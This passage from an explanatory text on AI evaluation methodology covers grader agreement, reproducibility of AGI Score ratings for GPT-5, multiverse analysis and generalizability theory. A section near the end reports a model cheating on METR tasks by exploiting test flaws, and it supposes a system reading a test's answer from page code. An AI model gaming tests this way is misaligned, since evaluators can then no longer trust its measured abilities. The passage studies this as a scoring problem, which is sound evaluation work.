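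In blind double scoring, two people grade each answer without knowing which system produced it or what score the other gave. A second grader who sees the first score may just confirm it, and their agreement would then mean little. Graders who know which system they are scoring may also be more generous to a famous new model because they expect it to do well.

Graders may be able to tell where an answer came from even when the model's name is hidden. Zhong and colleagues trained programs to distinguish each model's essays from human ones, and those that used e-rater's language features were right about 95% to over 99% of the time. Human graders may be worse at this, but someone who reads hundreds of essays could easily learn to recognize a model's style. Mixing in answers by people and asking the graders afterwards to guess each answer's source would show how well the blinding worked.

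When two graders disagree, a third can decide, which is called adjudication. In the example with 100 answers, the third grader would see the 15 disputed ones. Every answer then has a single verdict, but the evaluator should still report the original kappa of 0.31, because readers may otherwise assume that the first two graders agreed. Sending the third grader some answers on which A and B agreed is also worthwhile, because both may have made the same mistake.

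Publishing the answers, the rubric and each grader's scores lets outsiders grade the same material and calculate agreement for themselves. This would be easy for the judged parts of the AGI Score. If Hendrycks and colleagues published recordings of GPT-5's speech, for instance, anyone could check whether it deserved the 2 points. Evaluators who need to keep their questions private could publish a few examples and show the rest to an auditor.

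### Agreement on the wrong thing

Graders can agree perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. If a rubric for essays awarded one point per 100 words, any two people would give the same scores, but they would be measuring length. Trying to raise kappa can lead designers to write rubrics like this, because graders agree more easily on how many examples an essay contains than on whether those examples support its argument.

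An evaluator can check what a grader responds to by deliberately damaging good answers. They could take 50 essays that scored 5, replace the main example in each with an irrelevant one of the same length, and give both versions to graders who don't know about the change. The damaged versions should score lower. If they don't, the scores are poor evidence of reasoning in writing, even if the graders all agree. The swap might not change any of the seven e-rater features that Zhong and colleagues list, since the new example could have the same length, equally long words and no grammatical errors.

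## Would another team arrive at the same ratings?

Even if all the graders agreed, a second team could rate the same model differently. It might test the model on another day, write its own questions, or give partial credit where the first team gave none. It helps to separate three questions:

| Question | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Is the rating repeatable? | Team, questions, instructions and rules | Only the run |
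| Is it reproducible? | The published rules | The team, and everything the first team didn't publish |
| Is it robust? | The system and the ability | Choices on which reasonable evaluators could differ |

(Researchers in different fields use these words in different ways.)

A rating can be reproducible without being robust. Suppose a system takes the card-sorting test ten times and makes 16 or 17 errors each time. The adaptation point requires fewer than 15 errors, so the system fails every time, and an outsider using the same test would get the same result. But the rating isn't robust, because an evaluator who accepted 20 errors would have given the point.

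Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that the AGI Score scheme scores systems after testing them once. But Hendrycks and colleagues don't state how many times they ran each test, so outsiders can't tell how repeatable most of the ratings are.

For a few ratings, Khoja and Hiscott give the scores behind them:

| Test | GPT-5's result | Required for credit |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (hallucination rate) | Over 30% | Under 5% |
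| MindCube (spatial navigation memory) | 59.7% | Over 90% |
| SPACE (visual reasoning) | 70.8% on a subset | Over 80% |

The first two results are so far from the pass mark that another run would almost certainly fail too. The SPACE result is a little closer, but if the subset had 100 questions and GPT-5's true accuracy were 70.8%, GPT-5 would score above 80% only about 2% of the time. Another team would therefore probably see the same failures, though the scheme requires MindCube Tiny and the 59.7% may come from a different version.

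### What does an outsider lack?

Hendrycks and colleagues publish their task descriptions, example questions, many pass marks, and ratings for 47 parts of the ten abilities. They don't publish the following:

1. Transcripts: the exact questions and GPT-5's answers.
2. Item results: which questions GPT-5 got right and, in many cases, which tests it passed.
3. The two private sets of Raven's matrices behind the induction rating.
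4. The graders' notes: who judged the open-ended answers, and why an answer earned credit.

About 45 of the 100 points depend on scores in named exams or benchmarks, most of which an outsider can get. Another 4 depend on the private matrices. For the other 51 or so, a second team would have to write questions, judge answers, or find out how well people do, so it could follow every published rule and still give GPT-5 a different test.

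The model can also change. If OpenAI later adjusts how GPT-5's "Auto" mode sets thinking time, a second team may get different answers to the same questions. People could still use the original transcripts to check the grading, even if nobody could run the same system again.

An independent auditor could rerun the induction test without releasing the matrices. The transcripts and graders' notes for abilities such as writing are much easier to publish.

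### Why did GPT-5 lose a point?

An early version of the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a total of 58%, and a later version gives it 57%. Of the ten ability ratings, only working memory changed, from 5 points to 4.

The later version doesn't explain the change, but it probably corrects a mistake in the early version's summary table. That table gives GPT-5 a total of 5 points for working memory, while the early version's detailed table gives 2 for text, none for sound, 1 for vision and 1 for combinations of the senses, which add up to 4.

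It is also possible that GPT-5 earned a fifth point at some stage and somebody updated only one of the tables. The item results would show whether this happened. The change is too small to affect any conclusion about GPT-5, but it shows why detailed tables are useful, since any reader of the early version could find the inconsistency by adding four numbers.

Both totals remain in use. Hendrycks and colleagues give 57% on their website, while *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) starts from the 58% ratings and uses a different averaging rule that lowers the total to 24%. Fourati didn't test GPT-5 again, so the 24% isn't an independent rating. The scores from Khoja and Hiscott aren't independent either, because Khoja co-wrote the scheme and the SPACE result comes from internal tests at the Center for AI Safety. No outside team seems to have published a full rating of GPT-5 under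 the scheme.

### Vision: 2.8 points or 6.8?

GPT-5 has 4 of 10 points for visual processing. The rules for credit hide a good deal about the results behind this rating. To see how much, an evaluator can ask what GPT-5 would get if credit were proportional, so that three of five skills earned three fifths of the points:

| Part | Published rule | GPT-5's points | Results that fit | Proportional credit |
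|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 2 points for one of five skills, 4 for all five | 2 of 4 | One to four skills | 0.8 to 3.2 |
| Generation | 1 point for each of three tasks | 2 of 3 | Two tasks | 2 |
| Reasoning | 2 points for passing all five tests, otherwise 0 | 0 of 2 | Zero to four tests | 0 to 1.6 |
| Scanning | 1 point for all tasks, otherwise 0 | 0 of 1 | Unknown | Left at 0 |
| Total | | 4 of 10 | | 2.8 to 6.8 |

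The lowest total assumes that GPT-5 had one perception skill and passed no reasoning tests:

(1/5 × 4) + 2 + (0/5 × 2) + 0 = 2.8

The highest assumes four perception skills and four reasoning tests:

(4/5 × 4) + 2 + (4/5 × 2) + 0 = 6.8

This calculation keeps the original pass marks and assumes that the five skills within perception count equally, as do the five reasoning tests. It also assumes that those tests cover all of visual reasoning, although the paper mentions "similar miscellaneous skills" too. It scores scanning at zero, although GPT-5 might have passed some of the scanning tasks. If GPT-5 passed three of the four that the paper names, proportional credit would add another 0.75 points.

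The scores from Khoja and Hiscott help identify what GPT-5 failed. Its result on SPACE is below the pass mark for visual reasoning. Spotting implausible videos, one of the five perception skills, requires over 85% on a test called IntPhys 2. Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models do only slightly better than chance on it, so GPT-5 almost certainly lacked this skill. But these results account for only one failure in each group, so they don't narrow the range.

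They also write that current models still struggle with visual reasoning. This makes a total near 6.8 unlikely, though the published ratings don't rule it out.

GPT-5's AGI Score would rise or fall by less than three points, to between 55.8% and 59.8%, but the difference for vision alone is large. At 2.8 points, vision would be one of GPT-5's weakest abilities, and at 6.8 it would be above hearing, which has 6 (though proportional credit might change hearing's rating too).

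The range covers the scores GPT-5 could get under proportional credit, given what the researchers have published. It isn't a margin of error for the published 4 points, which may follow the scheme's rules exactly. If the researchers also published which skills and tests GPT-5 passed, the range would narrow to a single number.

### Trying every reasonable choice

In a multiverse analysis, researchers list the choices they could reasonably have made differently, calculate the result for every combination, and report all the results. Sara Steegen and colleagues introduced the name in 2016 in psychology, where a finding can depend on choices such as which participants to exclude.

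The published ability ratings are enough for a small example. Burnell and colleagues leave speed off their list of faculties, and they have a single faculty for memory, where the AGI Score has working memory, long-term storage and long-term retrieval. An evaluator could reasonably follow either group on each point. With equal weights for the remaining abilities, and the memory rating as the average of the three, this gives four totals for each model:

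| Speed | Memory | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Included | Three abilities | 27% | 57% | 30 points |
| Left out | Three abilities | 27% | 60% | 33 points |
| Included | One ability | 29% | 65% | 36 points |
| Left out | One ability | 29% | 70% | 41 points |

GPT-5 leads GPT-4 in every row, so its lead is robust to these two choices. Its total ranges from 57% to 70%, so the conclusion that it is a little over halfway to 100% depends more on them. Much of the increase comes from giving less weight to long-term storage, where GPT-5 scored zero.

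Ten choices with two options each already give 1,024 combinations. Finding the total for each is easy if an evaluator only has to recalculate scores, but very expensive if every combination requires new tests.

A multiverse analysis also can't show which choices are right. If 900 of the 1,024 totals are above 60%, that doesn't mean there is an 88% chance that the true total is above 60%, because someone decided which options to include, and some may be much better than others. The evaluator should therefore explain why each option is reasonable and show which choices change the result most.

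Some choices, such as whether a system may use tools, change what the rating means, so it is better to report their results separately than as one range. The LessWrong post *a bad definition of agi* argues that GPT-5's zero for long-term storage is unsurprising because the rules turn external tools off. That is only part of the explanation, since a model that saves nothing between sessions will fail even with a search engine. But a second team that allowed saved notes might give GPT-5 some of the 10 points for long-term storage.

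### The same scores at two percentiles

Two teams following the protocol of Burnell and colleagues could also get different results. To find a system's percentile, an evaluator has to combine its scores on several tasks into one score for the faculty. The researchers mention that there are many ways to do this, the simplest of which is to combine the task scores directly. They also suggest item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate ability from which questions someone answers correctly and how hard each question is.

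Even simple averages can disagree. Suppose an evaluator uses two attention tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human average | 80% | 50% |
| Human standard deviation | 5 points | 20 points |
| System's score | 90% | 40% |

The system's average is 65%, the same as the human average, so it is at the 50th percentile if human scores follow a bell curve. But another evaluator might first convert each score into standard deviations, so that a task doesn't count for more just because people's scores on it are more spread out. The system is 2 standard deviations above the human average on task 1 and half a standard deviation below it on task 2, which averages to 0.75 standard deviations above. If people's scores on the two tasks correlate at 0.5, this puts the system at about the 81st percentile.

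Both evaluators followed the protocol, tested the same people and got the same answers from the system. Converting to standard deviations seems better when tasks have such different spreads, but the evaluator should choose the method before seeing the system's scores. Otherwise, the evaluator could easily pick whichever average makes the system look better.

### How much do prompts, runs and questions matter?

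Burnell and colleagues ask for uncertainty estimates that cover the quality of the tasks (including prompt wording), how well the tasks isolate the faculty, and how much results vary between runs.

Some experiments from 2025 and 2026 give an idea of how large these effects can be:

1. Prompt: in Lencevicius's small test with ARC-AGI-3 games, an invitation to take notes raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's score by roughly 27 points.
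2. Presentation: Khoja and Hiscott describe a demonstration in which an engineer enlarged ARC puzzles without changing their logic, and models' performance dropped sharply.
3. Run: for nearly half of the puzzles that Beger and colleagues repeated, the classification of a model's stated rule changed between runs.
4. Questions: the 18-question memory tests by Galatzer-Levy and colleagues were too short to give some models a precise score.

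These experiments used different models and tasks, so they don't show which source is largest in general. To find out for a particular test, an evaluator can use generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s. It treats a score as one of many the evaluator could have obtained with other acceptable questions, prompts, runs or graders. The evaluator varies these conditions systematically and estimates how much each contributes to differences in scores.

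In a simplified version for one system, the error variance of its average score is

(prompt variance / prompts) + (question variance / questions) + (run variance / answers)

The divisors are the numbers of prompts, questions and answers in the test. "Prompt" here means the instructions around a question. Suppose a pilot study finds a prompt variance of 9, a question variance of 1,200 and a run variance of 400, all in squared percentage points. (The numbers are invented, but they are plausible for a model that gets about 80% of the questions right.) With 100 questions, one prompt and one run, the error variance is

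9/1 + 1,200/100 + 400/100 = 25

The standard error is the square root, 5 percentage points. The same formula shows what an evaluator would gain by collecting more answers:

| Test | Answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, one prompt, one run | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 100 questions, one prompt, ten runs | 1,000 | 4.6 points |
| 100 questions, five prompts, two runs with each | 1,000 | 3.8 points |
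| 1,000 questions, one prompt, one run | 1,000 | 3.3 points |
| 1,000 questions split among five prompts, one run | 1,000 | 1.8 points |

The last four tests require the same number of answers, but the last is far more precise. Running the same 100 questions ten times helps little, because it can't show whether those questions happen to be easy for this model. With other variances, the tests could rank differently. For example, repeated runs would help more if a model's answers varied a lot from run to run.

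The example also shows why repeatability can be misleading. If the first team reruns its 100 questions with the same prompt, only the run variance of 4 matters. The difference between its two scores has a standard deviation of

√(4 + 4) ≈ 2.8 points

A second team with its own prompt and questions faces the full error variance of 25, as does the first team, so the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of

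√(25 + 25) ≈ 7.1 points

If the first team's scores rarely differ by more than a few points, its test is reliable for its own questions and prompt, but the team couldn't expect another team to get a similar score.

Whether an error of 5 points is acceptable depends on how much the systems differ. In generalizability theory, this is expressed as the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between systems. If the systems' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the share is 100/(100 + 25), or 80%. If the systems are close competitors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the share is 9/(9 + 25), or about 26%, and most of the variation in leaderboard scores is noise.

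The method only works for interchangeable conditions. Ten reasonable wordings of the same instruction are a sample from a larger set, so it makes sense to average over them. But proportional and all-or-nothing credit are different rules, and averaging them would produce a score that follows neither. A multiverse analysis suits such choices better.

The estimates can also be poor. With only three prompts, for example, an evaluator can estimate only very roughly how much the choice of prompt affects the results, though that is still better than having no estimate.

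### What counts as success when a model cheats?

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimates were 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated. METR didn't consider the figures robust.

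An invented example shows why the counting rule can matter so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It succeeds honestly in four, fails in three, and cheats in three by exploiting a flaw in the test:

| How the evaluator counts cheating | Success rate |
|---|---|
| As failure | 4/10 = 40% |
| Not at all | 4/7 = 57% |
| As success | 7/10 = 70% |

If cheating counts as failure, the model's success rate is already below 50%, so its time horizon is shorter than 16 hours. Under the other two rules, it is longer than 16 hours, and it can be many times longer if success falls only slowly as tasks get longer.

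Counting a cheating run as a success is hard to defend in a test of ability, since the model didn't do the task. Leaving these runs out assumes that the model would have succeeded in them as often as in the others. If it cheats mostly on tasks it can't do, leaving them out makes it look too capable. Counting them as failures can make it look less capable than it is, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. The best solution is to fix the flaw that allowed the cheating and run those tasks again. Until then, the evaluator should publish the results under each counting rule.

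The time horizon doesn't rate a single mental ability, but the same problem can affect ratings that do. A system that takes the card-sorting test in a web browser might read the current rule in the page's code instead of working it out from feedback, and could then finish without an error. Hendrycks and colleagues have no specific rule for cheating, so one team might withhold the adaptation point, while another might fix the page and test the system again. A team that looked only at the number of errors would award the point.

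### Rating the same model twice

The most direct way to check whether two teams would arrive at the same ratings is to have them both rate the same model in the same month, using only the published rules, and exchange results afterwards. They should compare the 47 parts one by one, because the totals can be similar even when the teams disagree a lot on individual parts.

Suppose ten one-point parts are so close to the pass mark that each team has a 50% chance of awarding each point, while the teams agree on everything else. On average they will disagree on five of the ten parts. But some disagreements favour one team's total and some the other's, so the difference between the totals will have a standard deviation of only

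√(10 × 0.5) ≈ 2.2 points

Two teams might publish overall scores of 57% and 59% but give the model different ratings on particular abilities, such as recognizing a rhythm or finding its way through a maze. A reader who saw only the overall scores would think the teams had nearly reproduced each other's work.

The teams could then exchange transcripts and grade each other's. If they agree on a part, the original difference probably came from the questions or the run. If they still disagree about the same answers, the cause is the grading or the interpretation of the rules. A full exercise would be expensive, so it would make sense to start with the roughly 36 points that have no numerical pass mark, such as those for voice and most of long-term storage, because the published rules are least likely to produce agreement there.
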